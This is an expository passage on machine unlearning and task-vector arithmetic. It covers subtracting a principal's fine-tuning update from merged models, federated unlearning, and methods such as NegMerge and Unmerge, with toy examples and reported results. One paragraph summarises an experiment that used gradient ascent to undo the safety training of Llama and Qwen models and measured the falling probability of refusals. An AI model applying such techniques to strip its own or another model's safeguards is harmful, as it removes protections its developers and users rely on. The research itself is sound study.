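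They also looked at why some tasks separate well. The product ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the linearised model's output on x. If it were zero for every pair of a legal text and a machine manual, training the linearised model on the legal texts could not change its output on the manuals, or vice versa. For a CLIP model trained on satellite photographs, the kernel components the model used were much stronger on satellite photographs than on pictures of cars.

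Linearised fine-tuning has to be chosen before anyone trains, and the bureau would have to run the linearised model from then on. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that linearised fine-tuning can double memory use and make training take two to three times as long. A merge that keeps 85.4% of the specialists' accuracy also still has plenty of interference.

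### Overlap between task vectors

Most of the theory is about the overlap between two task vectors, meaning their inner product. This is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If it is zero, the vectors are orthogonal.

Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, give a short argument that orthogonal task vectors do not interfere. To a first approximation, adding Bruno's update changes the loss on Anna's texts by the slope of her loss times his change in the weights. The slope is usually unknown, because her data are private. But training moves the weights downhill, so they use her task vector, multiplied by a negative constant, in place of the slope. This gives

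change in Anna's loss ≈ −k · λ · (τ(Anna) · τ(Bruno)), with k > 0

which is zero when the vectors are orthogonal.

This argument fails in the product example. Anna's task vector is (1, 0) and Bruno's is (0, 2), so they are orthogonal, but each one's effect depends on the other's. The true slope of the output is (1, 1), and Anna's vector is a poor substitute for it. The extra 2 comes from the second-order term, which the approximation drops.

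According to the formula, if the vectors overlap positively, Bruno's update should lower Anna's loss, which is plausible when their work is similar. This holds only up to a point. Suppose the base value of some weight is 0, the best value for both of them is 1, and each has the loss (w − 1)²/2. Adding both updates at full strength moves the weight to 2, where each loss is 0.5, the same as at the base value. Whether the overlap is positive or negative, removing Anna's update will change the quality of Bruno's translations.

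Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, prove limits on the damage. If the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1, then for each task i

ℓᵢ(merged) − ℓᵢ(specialist) ≤ Lᵢ · C · (1 + ε)

Here Lᵢ bounds how sharply the loss curves, C bounds the squared length of the task vectors, and ε is the largest overlap between any two of them, suitably scaled. Negating a task vector raises another task's loss by at most L·C·(3/2 + ε). The bounds for merging and negation both grow with the overlap, but they are loose. Zeng and colleagues note that the base model's own loss is already within Lᵢ·C of the specialist's, so the bound for merging is no tighter than the one for leaving the base model unchanged.

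The same paper proposes shrinking an archive of task vectors by storing a smaller number of mixtures and reconstructing each vector when needed. This works best when the vectors have a lot in common. With four mixtures for eight image tasks, negating a reconstructed vector lowered average accuracy on the target task from 48.1% to 30.7%, while negating the original vector lowered it to 24.0%. A bureau with such an archive could no longer subtract Anna's contribution exactly, because her reconstructed vector would generally contain some of Bruno's and Carol's numbers.

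#### Aligned tasks

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* gives more exact conditions, though only for a single-layer transformer and tasks that each depend on a single pattern in the input. The edited model is θ(base) + τ₁ + λτ₂, and the aim is for it to fail at task 2 but still do well at task 1. The suitable values of λ depend on α, the correlation between the two tasks' patterns, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the tasks are unrelated (α = 0), λ can be zero or negative, as long as it is not too negative. If they are opposed (α < 0), a moderate negative λ works. If they are aligned (α > 0), the theorem provides a suitable λ only when α is not too close to 1.

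An experiment with coloured digits is consistent with this. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the experimenters controlled how strongly colour predicted the answer in each dataset. They then searched for the λ that produced the largest gap between the two accuracies.

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
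| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Opposed | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%. In the aligned row, λ = 0 describes a model that never received the second update, so the 90.5% comes from the first principal's data, not from a failure to forget. By the standard of the retrained reference, the removal is perfect. The close alignment prevents making the bureau's model bad at Carol's work while keeping it good at Anna's, but a departing principal has no claim to that.

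#### Shared features

Liu and colleagues look for the cause of disentanglement inside the network. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature, and list the features that affect the output on each task's inputs. They prove that if Anna's and Bruno's lists share no features, and the straight-line approximation holds, the two tasks are disentangled. This is because Bruno's training changes only the features on his list, which do not affect the outputs on Anna's texts.

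If the lists share a feature, Bruno's change to it and Anna's sensitivity to it are generally both non-zero, so the proof no longer applies. Liu and colleagues say fully separate lists are rare in practice. They would be especially unlikely for three translators, whose models must all use the same grammar and most of the same vocabulary.

Separate features would also make the corresponding columns orthogonal, and the angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP model do cluster sharply around 90°. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of that network, typically differ from a right angle by only about two degrees.

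Their practical proposal, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each principal's update to be orthogonal to each other and have length one. Anna can apply it without seeing anyone else's data. In experiments, the task vectors of different tasks also became more nearly orthogonal, and the accuracy of the eight-task merge on the largest CLIP network rose from 84.1% to 88.2%. Negation improved too, with target accuracy falling from 18.1% to 16.3%.

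Liu and colleagues report that this merge reached 100.08% of the specialists' accuracy, which they take as a sign that almost no interference was left. But this ratio can also be high because the specialists got worse. Dividing the merged accuracy by the ratio gives a rough average accuracy for the specialists of 94% with ordinary fine-tuning and 88% with OrthoReg. On the smallest network, the estimates are about 91% and 78%. If these estimates are right, Anna would get a cleaner separation but a noticeably worse assistant of her own.

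#### The limits of orthogonal decomposition

Principal component analysis and similar methods can split the weights after the fact into perpendicular parts, and one could then assign each part to a person. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what this can achieve.

They measure overlap by behaviour, as the inner product of the changes that two directions in the weights cause in a layer's activations, averaged over inputs. Let two abilities correspond to directions p and q of length one, with overlap γ, and let P be the projection that is supposed to separate them. If P changes each direction by at most a fraction ε, then

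overlap after projection ≥ γ − (2ε + ε²)

Suppose γ is 0.3. A projection that changes each ability by at most 5% leaves an overlap of at least 0.1975. To remove the overlap completely, the projection has to distort at least one ability by about 14%, since √1.3 − 1 ≈ 0.14. If Anna's and Bruno's skills use overlapping directions, no choice of perpendicular axes can separate them without damaging at least one of them.

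Zhang and colleagues state that they used language models extensively to work out their proofs, and that they corrected subtle errors in many of the proofs the models suggested. This proof is only a few lines long and easy to check by hand. The connection between directions in the weights and changes in the activations is less certain, because it also rests on the straight-line approximation. Their remedy is to represent task vectors with a much larger set of directions, of which each vector uses only a few. The practical gain was small on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, where this method averaged 31.6 across three tests, compared with 30.8 for principal components and 31.0 for random directions.

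None of this affects a bureau that has Anna's recorded update, because subtraction does not require the updates to be orthogonal.

### When training continues after the merge

So far Anna and Bruno have trained separately. Suppose instead that Bruno starts from a model that already contains Anna's update. His weights then depend on her update, even though she didn't train them. In the product example, he might adjust v until the output reaches 6. With Anna's u = 2 he stops at v = 3, but without her update he would have continued to v = 6. Subtracting her update from the finished model therefore leaves an output of 3, while the retrained reference gives 6.

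A single weight is enough to show how the error develops. The weight starts at 0, and every training step subtracts half the slope of the loss from it. Anna's loss is (w − 4)²/2, so one step moves the weight to 2, and the bureau records her update as +2. The bureau then trains on Bruno's data, whose loss is w²/2, so each step halves the weight.

| Steps on Bruno's data | Weight | After subtracting Anna's +2 | Retrained reference |
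|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.75 | 0 |

The reference stays at 0 because Bruno's loss is already at its lowest point there. Subtraction is exact right after Anna's step and becomes less accurate with every step that follows. After two steps, the bureau would be closer to the reference if it had not subtracted at all, because Bruno's training has already removed most of Anna's update and the subtraction removes it again.

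The correct amount to subtract is whatever remains of her update. For a loss with constant curvature h and a step size η, each step multiplies the difference between the models with and without Anna by the same factor, so after k steps

remaining difference = (1 − ηh)ᵏ × recorded update

In the example ηh is 0.5, and after three steps the remaining difference is 2/8 = 0.25. If later training does not depend on this weight, h is zero, the factor is 1, and subtracting the record is still exact. If ηh is 0.001, a hundred steps reduce the difference by about 10%. The curvature can also be negative, which makes the difference grow. With h = −1 the factor is 1.5, so Anna's 2 becomes 3 after one step and 4.5 after two. Subtracting her recorded 2 then removes too little.

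In a real network, h becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and it changes during training. For a language model, that matrix is too large to store, so the formula is more useful for explaining the error than for correcting it.

The bureau has to subtract Anna's update from the merged weights saved before the later training, then run that training again from the cleaned weights. This gives the reference exactly if the rerun is reproducible, and nobody has to repeat the individual fine-tuning that came before the merge. Adding back the original later change instead of rerunning the training gives the same result as subtracting Anna's update from the final weights. After one step in the example, the later change is −1, and 2 − 2 − 1 is again −1.

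If a full rerun would take too much compute, the bureau can subtract the record and then train a little more on the remaining people's data. Suppose the example has a second weight, which Anna also moves from 0 to 2 but which doesn't affect Bruno's loss. After two steps on Bruno's data the weights are (0.5, 2), and subtracting Anna's update gives (−1.5, 0). Three more steps bring the first weight to −0.19 and leave the second at 0, where it should be. Without the subtraction, extra training would still correct the first weight but would never move the second from 2. This toy loss has a single best value for the first weight, so training always returns there. A real network has many good settings, and further training can settle in a different one from the reference.

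### Removal without the training history

Some machine unlearning methods use neither a stored update nor a training log. The simplest is gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the data to be forgotten. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that such methods cannot reliably match a model retrained without that data, because the right correction depends on the order in which the original model learned its training data.

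In the one-weight example, if Anna trains first and Bruno then takes one step, the weight ends at 1. If Bruno goes first, his step changes nothing and Anna's then moves the weight to 2. The reference weight without Anna is 0 in both cases. Gradient ascent on Anna's loss, again with a step size of 0.5, takes the first model from 1 to −0.5 and then −2.75, and the second from 2 to 1 and then −0.5. No single number of steps brings both models to 0, and the gap between them grows by half with each step, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25.

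Yu and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with more parameters than data. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and then both undergo gradient ascent on the same examples. After enough steps t, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

c · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where c and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data. Eventually the two models are too far apart for both to be close to the same reference. In the one-weight example ρ is 0.5.

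They also experimented on Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, with the safety dataset first, second, third or last. They then tried to undo the safety training with gradient ascent and two gentler alternatives, and measured how far the log probability of refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you" fell. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama under gradient ascent, it fell by 14.9 when the safety data had come first, 7.2 when second, 8.2 when third, and 2.9 when last.

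In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the safety data came last. In two of those 13, gradient ascent and one of the gentler methods on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the refusals became more likely. Side effects also varied, with the loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems differing by more than 20% between orders. Because the results differ between orders, they cannot all be right, but Yu and colleagues did not measure which order came closest to a retrained model.

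This theorem does not cover subtracting a stored update, or methods that use the remaining people's data or prepare for removal during training. In the one-weight example, subtraction is exact when Anna's training came last, whereas gradient ascent in the language models made the least progress when the training to be removed came last. A bureau that intends to let people leave should therefore record the order of training along with the updates.

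### Federated unlearning

In federated learning, subtraction works after a single round as it does for any other average. The problem comes up in every later round, because each participant then trains from an average that already includes everyone else's updates. Federated unlearning means removing one participant's contribution from a model trained this way.

Suppose Anna and Bruno are the only participants, with the same two losses and equal shares. In each round, both take one step from the current joint weight, and the server averages their updates. After Anna leaves, the server tries to rebuild the model from Bruno's stored updates, applying each one in full instead of halving it.

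| Round | Anna's update | Bruno's update | Joint weight | Rebuilt from Bruno's stored updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1.25 | −0.75 | 1.75 | −1.25 |
| 4 | +1.125 | −0.875 | 1.875 | −2.125 |

If Bruno had trained alone, the weight would have stayed at 0. His stored updates are all negative after the first round because they partly cancel Anna's, and they are meaningful only in combination with hers. As training continues, the joint weight settles towards 2, but each further round adds nearly 1 to the rebuilt model's error.

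In replay, the remaining participants avoid the error by computing new updates from the cleaned model, round by round. If replay starts before Anna's first round and reproduces everything else, it is the same as retraining. The amount of computation depends mostly on when she joined. With ten participants and 100 rounds, replaying every round takes 900 local training runs by the nine who remain. If Anna joined after round 80 and the server saved the model at that point, 180 are enough.

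A server can also correct the stored updates instead of replacing them. In round 2, Bruno calculated a slope of 1 at a joint weight of 1. The cleaned model's weight is 0 and his loss has a curvature of 1, so his slope there should be 1 + 1 × (0 − 1) = 0. The corrected update is therefore zero, which is exactly right here because the curvature never changes. In a neural network, the server would have to estimate the curvature from past weights and updates, and a mistake in one round would shift the starting point of the next. Asking the nine participants for a genuine update every tenth round would limit this drift and would require 90 local runs instead of 900.

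This kind of correction requires the server to keep every participant's update from every round. That is 1,000 updates in this case, compared with ten task vectors for a one-time merge of the same people. The server also needs the joint weights at the start of each round, because a stored slope is of little use without the point at which the participant calculated it. For replay, the remaining participants must still have their data and be willing to train again, possibly years later and for the benefit of someone who has left.

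## Estimating a contribution that was never recorded

Suppose Carol leaves and the bureau kept no task vectors. It has the base model, the merged weights and the coefficients, and it can still get her leaflets. Unless it can repeat her original training exactly, it can only estimate her contribution.

### Why the merged weights are not enough

The bureau knows only the total for each weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has a billion equations and three billion unknowns.

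Statisticians would call Carol's update unidentifiable, because more than one value of it fits the base model and the merged weights. If the merge gave Anna and Carol the same coefficient, any list of numbers can be added to Anna's task vector and subtracted from Carol's without changing the merged weights. A method that uses only the base model and the merged weights must return the same answer for both versions of Carol's update, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

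If Anna and Bruno find their own task vectors, the bureau can subtract both from the total to get Carol's. Structure in the updates can also help. Researchers have recovered a common base model from several related models that differed from it only by low-rank updates.

The methods below use data instead. Carol's leaflets show what her update had to do, and Anna's and Bruno's texts show which abilities the model must keep. Even these data do not determine a single task vector, because two training runs on the same leaflets in different orders end with different weights.

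### Negation with a newly trained vector

The simplest way to estimate Carol's update is to train on her data again. The bureau

1. fine-tunes a copy of the model on her leaflets,
2. subtracts the weights that the copy started from, which gives an estimated task vector, and
3. multiplies this vector by a coefficient λ and subtracts it from the merged weights.

The copy can be of the base model or of the merged model. Suppose some weight is 0 in the base model and the loss on Carol's leaflets is lowest when it is 4. The merge added 2 for Carol and 1 for Bruno, so the weight is now 3, and the bureau should subtract 2 to bring it down to 1. Training on her leaflets from the base model until the loss stops falling gives an estimate of +4. Training from the merged model gives only +1, because the weight is already at 3. The right λ is 0.5 for a copy of the base model and 2 for a copy of the merged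 model. In a real network the right value varies from weight to weight, so any single λ is a compromise.

The bureau also has no retrained reference for finding the best λ. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ using held-out data. A common rule is to choose the λ that lowers accuracy on the target task the most while the model keeps at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. This rule makes sense for removing a skill that nobody wants, but it will often remove too much when applied to a departing principal's contribution.

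#### The original experiments

Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in 2022 to suppress a model's performance on a target task. In their image experiments, they also subtracted a random vector that matched the task vector's length in every layer. This reduced the largest model's target accuracy only to 60.9%, compared with 19.0% for negation, so the direction of the task vector matters. ImageNet accuracy fell by the same small amount in both cases, so the loss of general ability seems to come from the size of the change, whatever its direction.

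They also used negation to make a language model less toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on public comments with high toxicity ratings, computed the task vector, and subtracted it from the original GPT-2. An automatic classifier then rated a thousand texts from each model. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary encyclopedia text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
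|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector subtracted | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Negation reduced toxicity the most among the methods that left a usable model. Gradient ascent produced no toxic text because it destroyed the model's ability to write.

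Estimating a vector can take little compute. Ilharco and colleagues found that a task vector's direction settles early in fine-tuning, and that vectors from a few hundred steps worked about as well in merges as those from full training runs. They also found that most pairs of task vectors for different image tasks were close to orthogonal, but that vectors were more alike for tasks that involve reading digits, and for two sets of satellite photographs. If Carol's work resembles Anna's, a vector trained on Carol's leaflets will contain changes that Anna's work also needs, and negation will subtract those too. Negation will leave Anna's translations intact only if the model has what Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement.

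### Keeping only what several fine-tunes agree on

Each new fine-tuning run gives a different estimate. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) found that accuracy on the data to be forgotten could vary by up to 15 percentage points depending on the training settings. Researchers usually deal with this by training many versions, trying about 20 values of λ on each, and keeping the best one. *NegMerge* instead combines all the versions, so λ needs tuning only once.

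They train between 10 and 30 versions on the same data with different settings, such as the learning rate. An entry of the task vector survives only if it has the same sign in every version. They average the surviving entries, set the rest to zero, and subtract the result as in ordinary negation. With three versions and four weights, this gives:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
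| Version 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Version 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Version 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Combined | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

NegMerge keeps an entry only if several estimates of one person's update all agree on its sign, whereas TIES-Merging compares the signs of different people's updates. NegMerge needs little storage because the bureau can keep a running average and a list of the entries that have agreed so far, and discard each estimate after adding it.

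Kim and colleagues conjecture that entries with a consistent sign come from the data, while the others depend on the training settings. They tested this on photographs of cars, which the original model classified with about 60% accuracy. Subtracting only the consistent entries lowered accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 31.7% for the plain average and 40.2% for only the inconsistent entries. The consistent entries are clearly more useful, but the others also carry some signal.

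With 30 versions of the car model, about 10% of the entries survived. If each sign were an independent coin toss, all 30 would agree for only about one weight in 500 million, so the runs must have much in common. Some of this agreement could come from the base model and architecture, which the runs also share.

NegMerge lowered average target accuracy on the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used by one to three points more than the best single vector did, at about the same ImageNet accuracy. For the smallest model, NegMerge lowered it to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector. Using more versions did not always help. On the car photographs, 15 versions lowered accuracy to 26.0%, slightly better than the 27.4% from 30.

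These tests measure suppression, but Kim and colleagues also used NegMerge to remove a random tenth of the training photographs from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and compared the result with a model retrained without them. The retrained model classified 94.8% of the removed photographs correctly, since it had seen many similar ones, and NegMerge classified 96.6% correctly. On new test photographs, the retrained model scored 94.3% and NegMerge 92.7%. Over four measures, including one of privacy, NegMerge differed from the retrained model by 1.07 points on average, compared with 1.62 for the best single vector. The single vector was closer on the removed photographs, at 94.9%. A model that had memorized all of them would score about 100%, so matching the retrained model required a drop of only about five points.

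### Using the layers' inputs to locate an update

Unmerge, Tang and colleagues' method for networks trained on everyone's examples at once, uses the remaining people's data as well as Carol's. They look for a subtraction whose remainder behaves as though it had never included Carol's data, and define that remainder as the remaining people's part.

The method depends on how training changes a layer. A layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W. One training step on one example changes the matrix by

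ΔW = −η · e · xᵀ

where η is the step size and e is the error signal at the layer's output. Every row of this change is a multiple of x. After many steps on Carol's leaflets, each row of her update is a combination of the inputs that her leaflets sent into the layer. If medical texts never produce inputs in some direction, her training cannot have changed how the layer responds to that direction.

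The weights alone lack information about which input directions each person's text produces. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, Carol's leaflets produce inputs only along (1, 0), and Anna's contracts only along (0, 1). If the merged update is (0.7, 0.3), then Carol contributed (0.7, 0) and Anna contributed (0, 0.3). But if both kinds of text produce inputs along the same direction, the bureau again knows only the total.

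In a deep network this holds only approximately, because a layer's inputs change as earlier layers train. Tang and colleagues argue that the error is small when fine-tuning takes small steps, and treat the idea as a rule of thumb for networks trained from scratch.

#### The three-term objective

The bureau first runs Carol's data and everyone else's through the trained model, without training on any of it, and records the inputs to each layer. For each layer, it then finds a few directions that cover most of Carol's inputs. These directions span the forget subspace. It does the same with the other people's inputs to get the retain subspace.

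Let τ be the layer's whole update, from the starting weights to the trained ones, and τ(F) the part to subtract. Let P(F) and P(R) be matrices that keep only the part of an update that acts along the forget or the retain subspace. Unmerge chooses the τ(F) that minimises

‖(τ − τ(F)) · P(F)‖² + λ · ‖τ(F) · P(R)‖² + γ · ‖τ(F)‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is large if the remaining update still reacts to Carol's inputs. The second is large if the subtraction would change how the layer reacts to everyone else's inputs, and the third is large if the subtraction is big in any direction. The coefficients λ and γ set the relative importance of the last two terms. (This λ is a penalty, not a merging coefficient.)

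This problem has an exact solution, which is easiest to see for one direction at a time. Let t be the size of the whole update along one of Carol's directions, and b the amount to subtract. Let σ be the overlap between this direction and the retain subspace, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if the direction lies entirely inside it. The objective becomes

(t − b)² + λσ²b² + γb²

Setting its slope to zero gives

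b = t / (1 + γ + λσ²)

Tang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + γ + λσ²) the gain. With γ = 0 and λ = 4, the gain is 1 for an overlap of 0, 0.5 for an overlap of 0.5, and 0.2 for an overlap of 1. Unmerge therefore subtracts the full update along a direction that only Carol's texts use, such as one for drug names, but only a fifth of it along a direction for ordinary grammar.

For all the directions at once, let the columns of Q(F) and Q(R) be the chosen directions and let C = Q(F)ᵀQ(R) hold their overlaps. The solution is

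τ(F) = τ · Q(F) · [(1 + γ)I + λCCᵀ]⁻¹ · Q(F)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix to invert has only as many rows as there are forget directions, usually between 16 and 128, so a computer can solve it almost instantly.

#### A compromise along shared directions

Suppose Carol's inputs again lie along (1, 0), but Anna's now lie along (0.6, 0.8), so the overlap is 0.6. Each update equals its input direction, so the merged update is (1.6, 0.8). Removing everything along Carol's direction would remove 1.6, of which 0.6 is Anna's. With γ = 0 and λ = 4, the gain is 1/2.44, or about 0.41, and Unmerge removes 0.66. This leaves the layer with (0.94, 0.8), while the retrained reference would have (0.6, 0.8).

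In this tiny example, the bureau could solve for both updates exactly, because only Anna's can explain the 0.8. It can't do this with real inputs, which are spread over many more directions and only summarised by the subspaces. Along a fully shared direction, the bureau can't tell from the data how much of the update is Carol's. Unmerge subtracts a fifth there because of the chosen λ, and a different λ would change that fraction.

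Tang and colleagues solve for τ(F), then multiply it by a further coefficient α before subtracting it. In several of their experiments α was 2.5 and γ was 0.5, so they subtracted about 1.7 times the update along directions that only the forgotten data use. They say this is necessary because there are traces of the forgotten data outside the chosen directions. But a factor above 1 pushes the layer past its starting point, as negation does.

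#### How much the subspaces overlap

Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 53 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured the overlap between the inputs from five classes of trees and the inputs from the other 95 classes. The overlap fell from between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers to between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last group of layers.

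This fits what other researchers have found about image networks, whose early layers mostly detect edges and textures that occur in every kind of picture. Changing those layers to remove trees would also damage the network's recognition of everything else. Tang and colleagues therefore usually edited only the last 8 to 18 convolutional layers and the final classifier. Compared with editing every layer, this raised accuracy on the retained and test images by 2 to 5 points.

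The overlap also depends on how one chooses the forget directions. One version of Unmerge uses principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most, which also capture a lot of variation in the retained images. Another version trains simple linear classifiers to tell groups of forgotten inputs from the retained ones and uses the resulting directions. In the network's final layer, the average overlap was about 0.5 for the principal components and between 0.08 and 0.20 for the classifier directions.

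### How close Unmerge comes to retraining

In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then removed five related classes, which had 2,500 training images in total. They did this separately for trees, aquatic mammals and vehicles. The reference was a network trained from the same starting weights on the other 95 classes.

They summarise the results in a tug-of-war score, which multiplies three numbers:

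(1 − gap on forgotten images) · (1 − gap on retained images) · (1 − gap on test images)

Each gap is the difference in accuracy from the reference, so a perfect match scores 1, and forgetting too much lowers the score just as forgetting too little does. These are the averages over the three groups, for networks that started from pretrained weights:

| Method | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images | Score | Seconds |
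|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 1 | |
| Negation | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% | 0.858 | 4 |
| NegMerge | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% | 0.860 | 11 |
| SalUn | 6.1% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 0.937 | 112 |
| Kodge's projection | 0.3% | 99.4% | 77.6% | 0.962 | 8 |
| Unmerge | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% | 0.985 | 8 |

SalUn gives the forgotten images random labels and trains selected weights on them. Kodge and colleagues' projection method also compares forget and retain subspaces, but edits the full weights instead of the update. The Unmerge row shows the version that uses principal components.

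Negation did worst because it also damaged the classes it was meant to keep. In this comparison it subtracted a vector trained on the forgotten images alone, and that vector includes changes that other classes depend on. The penalty on retained inputs prevents much of this damage. When Tang and colleagues removed both penalties from Unmerge on the tree classes, its score fell from 0.987 to 0.480. Restoring only the penalty on retained inputs raised it to 0.984. The comparison may be a little unfair to NegMerge, which had three vectors to combine here instead of the 10 to 30 its developers recommend.

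The best version of Unmerge also led in most other settings. It scored 0.991 on CIFAR-100 networks trained from scratch. When removing cats and dogs from TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, it scored 0.990 with pretrained weights and 0.915 without them. On a small vision transformer, it scored 0.9975 in 34 seconds, compared with SalUn's 0.9949 in 474 seconds. No version was best everywhere. The one with principal components did best on pretrained CIFAR-100 networks but scored 0.923 on those trained from scratch.

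Unmerge's lead on the tree classes may be due to chance, since repeating the experiment with three random seeds gave 0.972 for the principal-component version and 0.974 for Kodge's projection. The scores also depend on settings that Tang and colleagues chose for every method by comparing the results with the retrained model, which a bureau would not have. They suggest increasing α until accuracy on the forgotten classes drops to 1%, which lowered the score on the tree classes by at most 0.003. This rule works because a network that never saw trees cannot name them, so the correct accuracy is known to be zero. But a translation model without Carol's contribution would still translate medical leaflets to some extent, and the bureau would not know how well.

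The image results also come from an optimiser that Tang and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, before it reached the exact solution given above. With its own settings, the exact formula did about as well as the early-stopped version, or better, in five of six tree experiments. In the sixth, it scored 0.65 and the early-stopped version scored 0.96.

A bureau would also need the right base model. When Tang and colleagues calculated the update from a different release of the same pretrained network, scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.47. Scores were much higher, at 0.94 to 0.96, when they treated the starting weights as zero and adjusted α.

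#### What remains inside the network

High accuracy scores do not prove that the network has lost the information. Tang and colleagues point out that blocking the forgotten class names in the original network's output matches retraining on the tug-of-war score and in their privacy test. They also found that a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features could still recognise the forgotten classes after every approximate method they tried, including their own.

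Tang and colleagues therefore looked at the features just before the final layer. In a network that never saw trees, the features of tree pictures are mixed in with those of other pictures, while a network trained on trees keeps them apart. They measured the distance between these two sets of features with four measures, and reported how much each method's distance differs from the retrained network's, as a fraction of the latter.

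For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, Unmerge with classifier directions reduced the gap from 0.67 to about 0.10. On TinyImageNet, the best version reduced it to between 0.06 and 0.08, while SalUn and another method that relabels images increased it to about 4. Random labels make the network give wrong answers but leave the forgotten images easy to pick out. For pretrained CIFAR-100 networks, the gap was 0.22 before removal, and Unmerge increased it slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.32.

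Tang and colleagues also ran nine membership-inference attacks, which predict whether an image was in the training set. For pretrained networks on TinyImageNet, the attacks' accuracy after Unmerge differed from their accuracy on the retrained network by 0.01 to 0.02 on average, compared with 0.04 to 0.26 for the other methods. On CIFAR-100 trees, Kodge's projection came closer to the retrained network than Unmerge did.

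#### Distance in the weights

These results do not show that Unmerge recovers the reference weights. Tang and colleagues compared updates by dividing the length of the difference between two updates by the length of the retrained one. Two networks retrained from the same pretrained weights on the same data, but in different orders, were 0.72 to 0.73 from the reference. The original network, which was trained on all the trees, was 0.75 from it, and after Unmerge the distance was still between 0.750 and 0.754.

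A network trained on the trees therefore has weights almost as close to the reference as those of another network trained without them. Most of the distance comes from the order of the training data, which an estimated subtraction cannot undo. For networks trained from scratch, even two retrained copies had almost perpendicular updates. A bureau that relies on estimation has to judge the result by how the model behaves.

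Behaviour varied more between methods. On the forgotten images, one version of Unmerge came closest to the retrained network's predictions, with a divergence of 5.3, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 for methods outside the Unmerge family. Another version had the largest divergence, 7.2, although its accuracy on those images was almost the same as the retrained network's.

### A test on a language model

Only one of the experiments used text. Tang and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on the TOFU questions about 200 invented authors. They removed 20 of these authors, who accounted for 400 questions and answers, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned on the other 180.

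The exact formula worked here, but only with different subspaces. Questions about different authors use similar language, and the forget and retain subspaces had an overlap of 0.87 to 0.91. With the original subspaces, the model forgot the retained authors as fast as it forgot the others. Tang and colleagues then removed the 1,024 main directions of the retained text from the forget data before choosing the forget directions, and the edit became selective.

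| Model | Forget quality | General usefulness | Probability of the forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| Retrained reference | 1 | 0.650 | 0.124 |
| RMU | 0.094 | 0.633 | 0.037 |
| Unmerge | 0.131 | 0.630 | 0.200 |

RMU is an unlearning method designed for language models. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the edited model and the retrained one. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference, which does not show that the models are the same. Unmerge and RMU both score above 0.05, although Unmerge leaves the forgotten answers somewhat too likely and RMU makes them too unlikely.

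Tang and colleagues call this a preliminary study. It uses one model, one set of authors to forget and one random seed, and they tuned Unmerge a little using the retrained model while leaving RMU at its default settings. They also had to set α to 64. The remaining directions carried little of the original update, so the edit mostly added a new change along directions specific to the forgotten authors. That makes it closer to suppression than to removing something training had put in.

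### When a principal's data resemble everyone else's

Removing a whole class is a favourable case because the removed images share something that the retained ones lack. Tang and colleagues also tried to remove 2,500 images chosen at random from all 100 classes. The original network classified nearly all of these images correctly. The network retrained without them still classified 75% correctly when trained from scratch and 85% when it started from pretrained weights, about as well as it classified new images.

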